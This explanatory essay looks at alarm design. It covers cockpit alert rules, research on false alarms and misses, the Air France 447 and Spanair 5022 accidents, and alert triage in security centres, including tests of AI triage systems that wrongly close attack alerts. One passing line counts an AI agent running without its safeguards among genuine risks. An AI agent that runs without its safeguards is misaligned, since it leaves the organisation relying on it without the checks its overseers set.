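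An inhibit can also block an alarm but still display the information. In the online forum thread *B737NG engine fire just below V1*, a pilot quotes Boeing's 757 manual on an inhibit that blocks the fire bell and main warning lights from the moment the crew raises the nose until the aircraft reaches 400 feet or 20 seconds have passed. A text message about the fire still appears on the display, and the bell sounds at the end of the delay if the fire warning is still active.

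### When the alerting system fails

In a dark cockpit, pilots can't tell a broken alert from a healthy aircraft. The circular therefore tells designers to assess the loss of the whole alerting system, any malfunction in it, and the loss of a single alert when the condition it covers occurs. They must also look for any single fault that could disable both a system and its alert.

Such shared faults can matter more than the reliability of either part. Suppose a pump fails on 1 flight in 100,000 and its alert is broken on 1 flight in 1,000. If the two faults are independent, the pump fails without an alert on 1 flight in 100 million. But if the pump and the alert share a power supply that fails on 1 flight in a million, that happens about 100 times as often. Making the alert more reliable would barely help, and the designer would have to give the two separate power supplies. Spanair 5022, one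 of the two accidents in the next section, took off without a warning that should have sounded.

Designers must also consider whether an alert could mislead pilots. An engine fire warning, for example, must make clear which engine is on fire, because the pilots could otherwise shut down the wrong one. The FAA asks for a way to test the main warning lights. This test confirms that the bulb and its circuit work, but not that the sensor would detect a fault.

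To avoid another ambiguity, the FAA requires visible signs that some alerts have been silenced. If pilots inhibit an alert manually, the cockpit should show this for as long as the inhibit lasts. If they clear a message while the fault remains, they should be able to recall it, and to learn from the display or their normal procedures that hidden messages exist. The circular has no similar provision for automatic inhibits like the A330's, so pilots have to know about those from training.

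### What the rule does about useless alerts

The FAA separates false alerts from nuisance alerts by their cause. A false alert results from a failure in the alerting system, including its sensors. A nuisance alert is an inappropriate or unnecessary alert from a system that is working as designed. If a working detector reports a problem that doesn't exist, the FAA therefore calls the alert a nuisance alert, though most other fields would call it a false alarm.

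Designers must minimise the effects of both false and nuisance alerts. The circular warns that frequent useless alerts add to pilots' workload, reduce their confidence in the system and may lead them to ignore a real alert. In adopting the rule, the FAA noted a trend towards "smarter alerting", in which built-in logic decides when an alert is appropriate. But neither the rule nor the circular sets a maximum rate for either kind. Manufacturers have to evaluate the alerts with pilots of varied backgrounds, and whether there are too many is a matter of judgement.

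If a faulty alert keeps sounding and makes it hard to fly, the pilots need a way to silence it. The rule requires that this be hard to do by accident or reflex, and that the cockpit clearly show the alert is off. Pulling a circuit breaker is not acceptable as the main method. For ordinary warnings and cautions, pilots can usually stop the flashing light and the noise by pressing the light, but the fault message remains. Clinicians who override a drug warning, by contrast, often remove both the noise and the information with one click.

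### Which do more harm, false alarms or misses?

A designer who makes alerts rarer usually has to accept more misses. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; journal version 2007) compared false alarms with misses in an experiment on 32 students. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge, and pressed a key if its value left a safe range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and the safe range changed every 30 seconds.

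After practice, each student completed 80 trials, half of which included a gauge failure. One group had no aid. The other groups had an aid that gave a spoken alert when it detected a failure, and the researchers told these students whether their aid was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. The two imperfect aids were each right in 60% of trials.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
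|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures the aid announced | None | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| False alarms | None | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Average response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Average response time after a correct alert | No alerts | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Accuracy score (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

The accuracy score measures how well the students told failures from normal readings. They were slower and less accurate with the aid prone to false alarms than with no aid. The aid prone to misses made no significant difference to their speed or accuracy.

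Students with the miss-prone aid responded to every correct alert as quickly as those with the perfect aid, so the misses did not weaken compliance. Their reliance was lower, which was sensible because 32 of the 72 silent trials contained a failure. They watched the gauge themselves and caught about 95% of the failures that the aid missed, but their joystick tracking suffered.

The false alarms reduced both responses. When the aid signaled a real failure, students took about four times as long to respond as those with the perfect aid, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They still accepted about a third of the false alarms. The aid never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until it raised an alert. But their tracking was worse than that of students with the perfect aid, even when no alert sounded. Dixon and colleagues infer that they kept checking the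 gauge while the aid was silent.

The researchers suggest several reasons for this but did not test them. The aid prone to false alarms spoke in 72 trials and the other in only 8, so the sound alone may have been distracting. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so they may have lowered the students' trust in the aid as a whole. The results also depend on the students being able to see the gauge throughout. A person who can't see the underlying problem would catch far fewer of the misses. The experiment counted a false alarm and a miss as equally bad, and failures occurred in half the trials. In an airliner, failures are rare and a single miss can be catastrophic, so these results alone don't justify making cockpit alerts less frequent.

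Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, tested alerts for a cockpit display of nearby aircraft. Systems prone to misses harmed performance more than those prone to false alarms, and a setting with four false alarms for every miss improved performance. These results favour more alerts, but the better setting evidently depends on the task, including how much effort it takes to check an alert or to watch for problems without one.

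The finding that false alarms affect both compliance and reliance has more support. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, tested whether the two are independent and again found that false alarms affect both. Experiments disagree about whether misses also reduce compliance. One possible reason people dislike false alarms is that they prefer an aid as cautious as they are. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation whose response bias*, tested this in simulated baggage screening by rewarding people for being more or less willing to report a threat. They found no tendency for people to agree more with an aid that was as willing to report a threat as they were.

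### Air traffic controllers and the "cry wolf" effect

If false alarms do this much damage in a laboratory, they should also lead professionals to react more slowly to real dangers or ignore them. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues looked for this "cry wolf" effect among air traffic controllers. The controllers' software raises a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close. The researchers used radar and alert records to establish which of 495 alerts were false and whether the controllers had changed an aircraft's course in response.

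Of the alerts, 45% were false, and rates ranged from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the additional unanswered alerts were real or that these controllers responded more slowly. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, reported much the same for 497 alerts at five facilities. In that study, aircraft did not lose the required separation more often at centres with more false alerts.

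About 55% of the controllers' alerts were therefore correct, almost the same as the 56% for the students' false-alarm-prone aid, so positive predictive value can't explain the different results. A better explanation is that the controllers already knew what was happening. Watching the traffic is their main job, and they often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. The students had to interrupt another task and do mental arithmetic to check the gauge. Controllers relied more on the software when a conflict was harder to picture, which fits this explanation.

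Wickens and colleagues conclude that the alert software needs no substantial changes, except perhaps to help with conflicts that are hard to picture. The evidence suggests only that false alerts did little harm to controllers who were already watching, not that the alerts did much good. An alert that arrives after the controller has acted adds nothing, so the system's value depends on the few conflicts that the controller has overlooked. A comparison of five facilities might also miss a modest effect, because the facilities differ in more than their rate of false alerts.

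Other studies suggest that controllers have to ignore many alerts. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that most of the alerts it examined received no response, and that many were very brief. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at centres handling cruising traffic were nuisance alerts. They based these estimates partly on whether controllers responded, which has the same weakness as judging drug warnings by override rates.

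*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) explains that some nuisance alerts persist after the controller has acted, because the software hasn't detected the solution. The reassuring results from 2009 came from centres where about half the alerts were real, so they may not hold for a system with far fewer real alerts.

### When pilots switch off terrain warnings

Terrain warnings can distract pilots who deliberately fly below the height at which the system begins to alert, according to an FAA notice described in Phelps's *FAA Issues Notice Warning Pilots Not To Silence TAWS Alerts*. Some pilots respond by using a switch to inhibit the alerts. Accidents have happened after pilots inhibited or ignored warnings and then lost sight of the ground in worsening weather. These were controlled flights into terrain, in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground without realising the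 danger.

A pilot who sees the hill ahead learns nothing from an alert about it, so switching off the warning can make sense at first. But if cloud then hides the hill, an alert would be new information and might save the aircraft, and the warning is still off. The pilot is also likely to be busier by then and less likely to remember to switch it back on. The A330's automatic inhibit avoids this problem because it ends at a set height without anyone having to remember it.

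The FAA recommends that charter companies and operators of private aircraft review their training on the switch. Training may help pilots remember the risk, but it doesn't remove the nuisance alerts that led them to use the switch. A design change might do more. The circular already recommends that a silenced alert sound turn back on automatically, unless a clear sign in the pilot's forward view shows that it is off. A terrain switch that worked this way could give a pilot flying low in clear weather a few minutes of quiet, then restore the warnings before the weather changed, but it would also bring back some of the nuisance alerts.

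## Two air accidents in which a warning stopped or never sounded

Unlike a pilot who has switched off a terrain warning, the crews of Air France 447 in 2009 and Spanair 5022 in 2008 did not know why their cockpits were quiet. On the Air France flight, the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because a software rule rejected the data the warning relied on. On the Spanair flight, a warning that the wings weren't set for takeoff failed to sound, and investigators could not establish why.

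### Air France 447

The angle at which an aircraft's wings meet the air is called the *angle of attack*. If it becomes too steep, the wings lose much of their lift and the aircraft stalls. Pilots recover by lowering the nose to reduce the angle. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, describes how an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled over the Atlantic and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

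At 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the aircraft's three airspeed probes, and the speed shown on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight-control computers switched to the A330's backup mode, in which a stall warning replaces the automatic protection against stalling. The warning consists of a voice repeating "stall", a sound like a cricket, and a general warning light.

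The captain had left the cockpit to rest. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects and the copilot raises the nose | Two short bursts within ten seconds |
| 2:10:51 | Aircraft still climbing, at about 37,500 feet | Starts to sound continuously |
| About 2:11:06 | All three displayed airspeeds agree again, at 185 knots | Continues |
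| About 2:11:45 | Captain has just returned; aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute | Stops after 54 seconds |
| About 2:12:17 | Copilot lowers the nose | Returns soon afterwards |

The two early bursts were shorter than they should have been. The angle that triggers the warning depends on the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound, and the iced probes made the measured value far too low. BEA calculates that this raised the trigger angle to about 10 degrees and probably cut at least four seconds from the warning. The two bursts together lasted little more than a second, and BEA thinks such brief bursts may have led the crew to doubt the warning when it returned.

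### Why the warning stopped

The A330's stall warning can't operate when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, because the computers then treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. According to the BEA, the sensors need enough airflow to give a valid reading, and the rule is meant especially to prevent false alarms. The rule makes sense for an aircraft taxiing slowly.

Flight 447 was moving much faster than that. Its last recorded descent rate was 10,912 feet a minute, or about 108 knots, and its ground speed was 107 knots. But its angle of attack had passed 40 degrees, so the air no longer flowed straight into the forward-facing probes, and they measured too low a speed. Under the rule, a low reading counted as a sign of weak airflow. A very deep stall can produce the same reading, so the warning was most likely to fail when the stall was at its worst.

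When the copilot lowered the nose about half a minute later, the angle of attack decreased, the measured speeds became valid again and the warning returned. Lowering the nose was correct, but to a pilot who didn't know about the 60-knot rule, it would have seemed to cause the stall and raising the nose again would have seemed to stop it.

The warning returned ten times before the aircraft hit the sea. The English version of the report links two of these returns to nose-up inputs, which contradicts both this mechanism and the report's account of the flight. This link may be a translation error, since the BEA treats the French text as authoritative.

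### How much the silence mattered

The silence probably did not cause the accident. The warning had sounded for 54 seconds without prompting the copilots to lower the nose, and neither of them ever mentioned it. Recovery was doubtful by the time it stopped. BEA writes that from about 2:12 only an extremely purposeful crew that understood the situation well might have regained control. Its opening summary doesn't list the end of the warning among the events that led to the accident.

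The silence may have done more harm by making the problem harder for the captain to understand. He re-entered the cockpit about three seconds before the warning stopped. He had probably heard it on his way in, but he had missed the events that led to it, and the copilots could tell him only that they had lost control. BEA concludes that the warning's repeated starts and stops made his analysis more confused. The crew never spoke about the warning, so we cannot know whether its return also discouraged the copilot from keeping the nose down.

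BEA gives several possible reasons why the copilots ignored the continuous warning. Another alert, a tone for leaving the assigned altitude, had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the warning began. The copilot at the controls may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast, since he mistook other signs, such as the shaking, for excessive speed. He may also have believed that an A330 couldn't stall, which is true only in normal mode.

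Some other crews did respond to the warning. BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s or closely related A340s lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The stall warning sounded in nine of them. Many crews who heard it in such incidents were surprised and thought it inconsistent with the situation, but five of the 13 deliberately descended after a stall warning. None of the 13 aircraft left its safe range of speeds and angles. In the German mammography study, radiologists took rare alerts seriously, but they had time to look at the image again. A pilot who hears a rare alert during an emergency may have no time to check it and no experience of it being right.

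### The message that the crew never received

An earlier missing warning may have mattered more. The computers had switched to the backup mode because of a check designed to detect problems such as several iced probes, but the cockpit screen didn't show that the airspeed readings were unreliable. It listed consequences, including the loss of the autopilot and the change of mode, and gave a maximum speed but no minimum. BEA suggests that this could have led the crew to see excessive speed as the main danger.

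The copilots noticed that they had lost reliable speed readings but didn't connect this with the procedure for it, which is to switch off the automatic aids and set a known nose angle and engine thrust. The 13 earlier crews didn't follow the procedure either. Doing very little at that point would have been fairly safe. In BEA's simulation, an aircraft left alone after the autopilot disconnected rolled gradually to the left but changed altitude only slightly. A message that the speed readings were unreliable, with the nose angle and thrust to set, would have reached the crew more than 40 seconds before the continuous stall warning.

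The *flight director*, a pair of bars on the display that shows pilots which way to steer, added to the problem. The bars disappear when the computers can't find two speeds that agree, and return automatically about a second after two agree. On Flight 447, they came back four seconds before the continuous warning began, directing a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. BEA thinks the copilot may have followed them and that they made the stall warning less believable. Agreement between two speeds is weak evidence that they are right, because ice can affect both probes. In two of the earlier incidents, crews re-engaged the autopilot when two speeds agreed but were both wrong.

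BEA recommended that EASA, the European regulator, require a review of how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds. It also called for a review of the logic that brings back the flight director, and asked EASA to decide when a stall warning must include a dedicated visual sign. Flight 447 had no such sign. The A330 doesn't display the angle of attack directly, and the stall marker on the speed scale disappears when the computers reject the speeds. In 2009, EASA had already ordered airlines to replace the aircraft's model of speed probe. Better probes should make false speeds rarer, but they don't change what the stall warning does below 60 knots.

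### Spanair 5022

Flaps and slats are panels that extend from an airliner's wings to give more lift at low speed. *Report A-032/2008* (2022), from Spain's accident investigation commission (CIAIAC), describes how an MD-82 bound for Gran Canaria took off from Madrid with both retracted. The plane reached a height of 40 feet and hit the ground about 14 seconds after leaving the runway. Of the 172 people on board, 154 died.

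The crew had prepared the aircraft properly an hour earlier, with the flaps at 11 degrees. They noticed that a temperature probe was far too hot and returned to the stand, where a mechanic disconnected the probe's heater. When they prepared to leave again, the captain interrupted the checklist just before its last item, the flaps and slats, and asked the first officer to request permission to taxi. They missed the flaps again in the pre-takeoff briefing. In the final check, the first officer recited "eleven", the correct setting, but the flight recorder showed the flaps at zero.

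The MD-82 has a takeoff warning for this kind of mistake. If a pilot pushes the throttles forward on the ground with the flaps or slats wrongly set, a horn sounds and a recorded voice names the problem. The cockpit recorder picked up no warning. The throttles moved forward a full minute before the aircraft left the ground, while it was still stationary, so a warning then would have let the crew abandon the takeoff without any risk.

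Four seconds after takeoff, the stall warning did work, with a shaking control column, a horn and a voice. The first officer asked whether an engine had failed, and the captain asked how to turn off the voice. As on Flight 447, pilots who believed nothing was wrong with the aircraft failed to understand a loud warning during an emergency. The earlier horn, which never sounded, would have given them the same chance to save the aircraft much sooner and in far easier conditions.

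### What the investigators found out about the missing horn

The hot temperature probe seemed an important clue. A relay, an electrically operated switch, signals to several systems whether the aircraft is on the ground or in the air. The probe's heater should run only in the air, and the takeoff warning should work only on the ground. If the relay had stuck in its "air" position, that would explain why the probe was hot and why the takeoff warning didn't sound.

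Past faults made this plausible. Between 2000 and 2008, airlines reported 103 cases of abnormal probe temperatures to Boeing, and mechanics fixed 71 of them by replacing the relay. In 13 other cases, the takeoff warning failed its preflight test, and replacing the relay fixed it. In six more cases, the probe was hot and the warning also failed its test, and replacing the relay fixed four of them.

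CIAIAC recovered the relay from the wreckage and had it examined three times. Two of the heater's contacts had fused together at some point and later separated, which could explain the hot probe. But the relay has separate contacts for the takeoff warning, and these still worked when the examiners clamped the heater's contacts together. A failure of the whole relay was also unlikely, because other systems on the same power supply had behaved normally. CIAIAC could not reliably establish why the warning had failed.

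The mechanic had treated the hot probe as a fault in the heater. The airline's list of permitted defects allowed the aircraft to fly with the heater off if the crew expected no icing, and European rules didn't require anyone to find the cause first. Given Boeing's records, testing the takeoff warning at that point would have been worthwhile, although the test might have missed an intermittent fault.

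### How a missing warning comes to look like a passed check

Like any alert that rarely sounds, the takeoff warning can be broken for a long time before anyone notices. If crews set the flaps wrong on one takeoff in 10,000, a pilot who makes 500 takeoffs a year would need the warning only about once in 20 years.

Pilots are also more likely to find out when the takeoff warning works than when it fails. CIAIAC found 51 reports of takeoff warnings in a NASA database of incidents that aviation staff report voluntarily. In 27 of them, the crew had tried to take off with the aircraft wrongly set, and so learned that the horn catches mistakes. Crews usually don't notice a broken horn, because they have set the flaps correctly and a working horn would be silent too.

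CIAIAC's account of the flight doesn't suggest that the Spanair pilots deliberately relied on the horn. The more likely danger is that standards slip gradually. CIAIAC notes that checklist mistakes seldom have consequences in a system with so many safeguards, so crews get little feedback and the decline can go unnoticed. If a pilot skips the flap check and hears no horn, the silence seems to confirm that everything is in order.

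Spanair's checklist required a test of the takeoff warning only before the first flight of the day, so a later failure could go undetected for the rest of that day's flights. The accident happened on the second flight. The manufacturer had recommended a test before every flight since 1987, when another MD-82 crashed at Detroit without its flaps or slats extended and with no electrical power to its takeoff warning. Three of five other European airlines that flew the type tested the warning before each flight.

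After Detroit, an FAA review found that most of the takeoff warnings then in use could fail without crews noticing. Regulators had classed these warnings as non-essential because they only backed up the pilots. They were considering the warning's failure on its own, but the danger comes when the warning and the crew fail on the same flight. The FAA later adopted stricter criteria for new designs, but the older MD-82 didn't have to meet them.

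### How a system can show that it works

The FAA review recommended testing the takeoff warning before each flight and adding a light to show when it has no power. The light would have revealed the problem at Detroit, but probably not the one at Lanzarote in 2007, where an MD-83 took off without flaps or slats. The aircraft banked by up to about 60 degrees before the crew regained control and landed. An open circuit breaker had left its systems in "flight mode", in which the takeoff warning doesn't operate. CIAIAC (2022) found that the aircraft had been in this state since a maintenance check the night before.

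At Lanzarote, the inhibit that silences the takeoff warning in flight worked correctly, but it received a false indication that the aircraft was airborne. Testing the horn detects this kind of fault as well as a loss of power, because the horn sounds only if the whole chain works, including the signal that the aircraft is on the ground. The test can't detect a fault that develops afterwards.

After the Spanair accident, EASA required a test of the warning before every flight. Defense Daily reported that the US accident investigation board also urged new checklists and onboard safeguards. In July 2009, another Spanair crew noticed a hot probe while taxiing, remembered the accident and ran the new test, which the warning failed. They checked the flaps themselves before taking off and reported the fault. Mechanics in Barcelona tested the warning again and found nothing wrong, but they replaced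 the relay anyway, and the high probe temperatures stopped.

A more direct solution is a status signal that appears only when the aircraft is ready for takeoff, like the green tick in AI Consult. The MD-82 already had something similar. A blue light showed when the slats were in a takeoff position, and a green light showed when reserve engine power was available, which required the slats to be out. Both lights were presumably off as the Spanair crew taxied to the runway, but the crew didn't notice. An unlit light is also silent, so it helps only if someone checks it. A status signal therefore works better if the crew must confirm it before continuing, but this makes it an interruption.

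### How a system can show that it cannot tell

A test before takeoff would not have helped on Flight 447, because its stall warning was working. The pilots needed to know that the warning had stopped because the computers had rejected the data, and that the stall might not be over. The simplest solution is a separate message that the stall warning is unavailable. But the two copilots had already failed to make sense of several messages, and another might not have helped.

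Another option is to keep the warning on until valid data show that the stall has ended. This would have prevented the misleading pattern on Flight 447, where the warning stopped as the stall deepened and returned as the nose came down. But if the sensors failed, a false warning could also continue indefinitely. Lowering the nose unnecessarily at 35,000 feet usually means losing only some altitude, but just after takeoff it could fly the aircraft into the ground. The best rule for doubtful data may therefore depend on altitude.

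## Alert triage in security operations centres

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers for signs of attack. Some organisations run their own, and others hire an outside firm that watches many customers at once. Thousands of times a day, staff and software in such a centre discard alerts that look harmless. On Flight 447, a software rule similarly discarded readings that looked invalid, and the stall warning stopped.

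### How an event becomes an alert

Computers log what happens on them, such as logins, file changes and programs starting. The centre collects these logs, along with alerts from tools such as antivirus software, in a security information and event management (SIEM) system. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes how the SIEM converts the records to a common format and compares them with *detection rules*. Each rule describes a suspicious pattern, such as a string of failed logins followed by a successful one. If the records match a rule, the SIEM adds an alert to the analysts' queue.

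An analyst then performs *triage*, which means looking up related activity and either closing the alert as harmless or escalating it to more experienced colleagues. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further review. An attack can continue if the analyst closes its alert by mistake, whereas an unnecessary escalation wastes a colleague's time.

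Senior staff who hear nothing therefore can't tell whether no rule matched or whether someone closed the alert.

### Why so few alerts are real

When a disease is rare, screening for it produces mostly false alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) showed that the same problem is much bigger in detecting attacks on computers. Axelsson's example is a small site whose computers log 1,000,000 records a day, including 10 from each of two intrusions. If the software judges the records in batches of 10, it judges 100,000 events a day, only two of which are intrusions.

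| Harmless events that trigger an alert | False alarms a day | Real alerts, if the detector catches every intrusion | Real alerts, if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 66% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1% |

If a detector wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, 98% of its alerts would be false. Catching more intrusions barely increases the share of alerts that are real, so Axelsson concludes that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for a detector. For several detectors that researchers had tested by then, between one alert in 10 and one in 1,000 would have been real.

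The same arithmetic makes silence look much better than it is. In Axelsson's example, an event that triggers no alert is almost certainly harmless, however bad the detector. Even with the detector switched off, silence would be correct for 99.998% of events. A high percentage is therefore almost no guide to how many attacks a system misses.

Axelsson also expected analysts to lose faith in a detector if half its alerts were false. That expectation came from research on factories and power stations, because nobody had tested it in computer security. It may be too pessimistic, since air traffic controllers coped well with nearly that share of false alerts. But an analyst, unlike a controller, usually learns of a problem from the alert.

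### What analysts call a false alarm

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security staff and interviewed 21 at seven centres, mostly in the UK. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often report attacks that haven't happened. The 99% in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate, but *CORTEX* (2025), which presents an AI triage system, cites it as a finding of empirical studies.

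The interviews suggest that most of this 99% consists of what one participant called "benign triggers", where the rule matches the pattern it was written for but the activity is legitimate. One customer sold furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that can do great damage, so every sale set off an alert about an attack on the database. Another team traced a flood of unusual traffic to a new security tool that colleagues had installed without telling them.

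These are nuisance alerts, and a more sensitive detector wouldn't remove them. The software would need information about what the company sells, when its staff work and what its other departments have just installed. Analysts often lack this information too, especially at outside firms whose customers share little about their networks. Analysts at these firms also feel pressure to report anything suspicious, for fear of seeming incompetent or incurring a fine, so they pass nuisance alerts on to customers.

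Better figures now exist, though few come from neutral sources. Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, cite measurements from a centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01%, or about 2 to 13 a day, belonged to real attacks, and 49% correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business reason.

Alerts about AI tools are a newer source of noise, because a program that writes code for a developer can look like an intruder. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that 94.1% of such alerts were noise, 5.8% were genuine risks, such as an AI agent running without its safeguards, and 0.02% were real attacks. At that rate, its sample of about 73,000 alerts would contain only about 15 real attacks. The article is by a company that handles alerts for its customers, so it benefits if readers think they can't handle their own, and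 the company classified the alerts itself.

*ADR* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring AI agents in a large organisation, reports very different figures. Analysts judged 34% of its alerts to be real problems, 17% to be real but not malicious, and 49% to be false. They saw only the alerts that had passed through the system's automatic stages, so the two sets of figures are compatible, and the difference may largely reflect how much filtering came first.

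The best-known recent figures on workload come from Prophet Security, which sells AI triage. *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (Davison, 2026) reports the company's survey of 250 professionals, whose organisations left an average of 28% of alerts uninvestigated. An investigation took about 75 minutes. At that rate, investigating 50 alerts a day would occupy about eight people full time, and three-quarters of the organisations received more than 50. Of those surveyed, 60% said an uninvestigated alert had later turned into a serious incident. Prophet has a commercial interest in these answers, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute. A centre with too few analysts is already ignoring alerts, usually without having decided which ones are safest to ignore.

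### The alerts that Target did not act on

In late 2013, attackers stole 40 million payment card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million people from Target, a large US retailer. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the breach from press reports and expert analyses, because Target had not yet finished its own investigation.

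| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November | Attackers first enter Target's network, reportedly with a supplier's stolen login |
| About 28 November | Symantec antivirus software detects malicious activity on a server |
| 30 November | Attackers install software for sending card data out; FireEye, a newer detection tool, raises alerts about the same server |
| 2 December | Attackers install an updated version, FireEye raises more alerts, and data begins to leave |
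| 12 December | The US Justice Department tells Target about the breach |
| 15 December | Target removes most of the malicious software |

*Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (Schneier, 2014) quotes a Bloomberg Businessweek report that the first FireEye alerts came before any card data had left Target's network, so a prompt response could have prevented the theft. The data then flowed out for about two weeks, so even a response several days late would have limited the damage.

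According to Alahmadi and colleagues, Target's centre in Bangalore picked up the alert and escalated it to the one in Minneapolis, which took no action. FireEye could also have deleted the malicious software automatically, but Target's staff had disabled this feature. Most centres avoid automatic responses because a response to a false alarm could disrupt the business. If Target's staff thought as their peers did, useless alerts had weakened both the human response and the automatic one.

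The Senate Commerce Committee's staff suggest that Target's team may have taken the alert for a false alarm if the system raised alarms frequently. This is conjecture, and their report gives no figure for how many alerts Target received. If the Minneapolis team had too many alerts to review, a shorter queue would have helped. But a filter that removed the least informative alerts might have removed this one, because it had the generic name "malware.binary".

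A more informative alert seems a better remedy. FireEye had reportedly worked out the addresses of the servers that would receive the data. A message that a Target server was about to send data to an unknown outside address would have been much harder to dismiss.

Combining the alerts would have helped too, since two products had flagged the same server within days. Suppose only 1 in 50 FireEye alerts is real, and Symantec is 100 times as likely to flag a compromised server as a healthy one. If the two products' errors are independent, the second alert raises the chance of a real attack from 2% to about 67%. An analyst who sees the two alerts in different queues would give each only a 2% chance of being real.

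### Exclusions that nobody removes

When a rule produces too many useless alerts, staff usually add an *exclusion*, which stops the rule from firing in a particular circumstance. For example, they might exclude a backup program that needs to read the whole disk. An exclusion resembles a cockpit inhibit, but it doesn't end at a set height or time.

Dhananjeyan and U tracked exclusions over nine years in SigmaHQ, a public library of detection rules. Its maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An exclusion had an 87% chance of still being in force three years after someone added it. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the library's only protection against a type of attack, so the maintainers don't seem to have reviewed the riskiest ones first.

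When the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 17% of the changes the method had counted as exclusions were something else. The rules in a public library may also differ from the private rules of a working centre. But Dhananjeyan and U's explanation would apply to both. Adding an exclusion is quick and solves an immediate problem, while removing one requires knowing why it is there and whether anything now depends on it.

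In hospitals, alerts accumulate for much the same reason. In security it is the silences that accumulate.

### AI that closes alerts

AI triage systems do the first review of alerts in place of an analyst. A language model receives an alert, searches the SIEM for related activity, and either escalates the alert or closes it with a written reason. Some systems, including CORTEX, divide the work between several models. Analysts may never see the closed alerts.

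In the Prophet survey, 40% of organisations already used AI in their daily security work. Yet in a survey by the vendor Filigran, only 8% of 168 security leaders said they would trust AI to make security decisions without human approval, according to *AI Threats and Alert Fatigue Challenge Cybersecurity Teams* (Maundrill, 2026). The questions and respondents differed, so the two figures may not conflict. But closing an alert is a security decision, even though it feels less like one than shutting down a server does.

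Tsegai and colleagues ran the most detailed test of how often these decisions are wrong. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a test network, including a staged attack, through a working SIEM. They sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. They then tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, under five common ways of organising its work, with the same search tools in each. They also tested AIDA, their own design.

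| | Best of the five | Worst of the five | AIDA | Closing every alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts wrongly closed | 40.4% | 70.2% | 3.1% | 100% |
| Closed alerts that were harmless | 92% | 86% | 99.3% | 82% |
| Alerts sent to analysts | 11% | 11% | 18.4% | 0% |

The second row shows why a buyer should ask for the figure in the first. The system missed two in five attack alerts, although its 92% accuracy on the alerts it closed makes it sound usable.

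The common methods failed partly because the model treated an empty search result as a sign of safety, when it may mean only that the model searched in the wrong place. With one method, the model closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when they found something. Asking the model to review its own work made its decisions worse. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

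AIDA divides these jobs among three agents, each a copy of the model with its own instructions. The first investigates and commits to a verdict. The second is given the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. The third makes the final decision, and may close an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or if the search was thorough enough. AIDA made an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, which is sensible because nobody else will check a closed alert. The second agent may not be worth including, though. In a smaller test, removing it cut the text the model had to process by more than half and made no clear difference to accuracy.

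AIDA's miss rate would probably be higher than 3.1% in real use. Two noisy kinds of scanning produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and AIDA missed four of the other five. Five alerts are too few to estimate a rate, but some of them came from a more advanced stage of the attack, when a miss could matter more. On the other hand, an attack usually sets off many alerts, and catching one may be enough. Newer models may also do better than GPT-4.1.

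The base rate also matters, because attacks made up 18% of the sample, compared with 0.01% at the centre that Dhananjeyan and U cite. AIDA escalated about 1.2% of harmless alerts. If it did the same at a centre with 24,000 alerts a day, it would send analysts about 280 false alarms and two real alerts a day. This would spare them nearly 99% of the queue, at a cost of about $2,600 a day. But fewer than 1 in 100 of the alerts they saw would be real, so they would still face Axelsson's problem after AIDA's triage.

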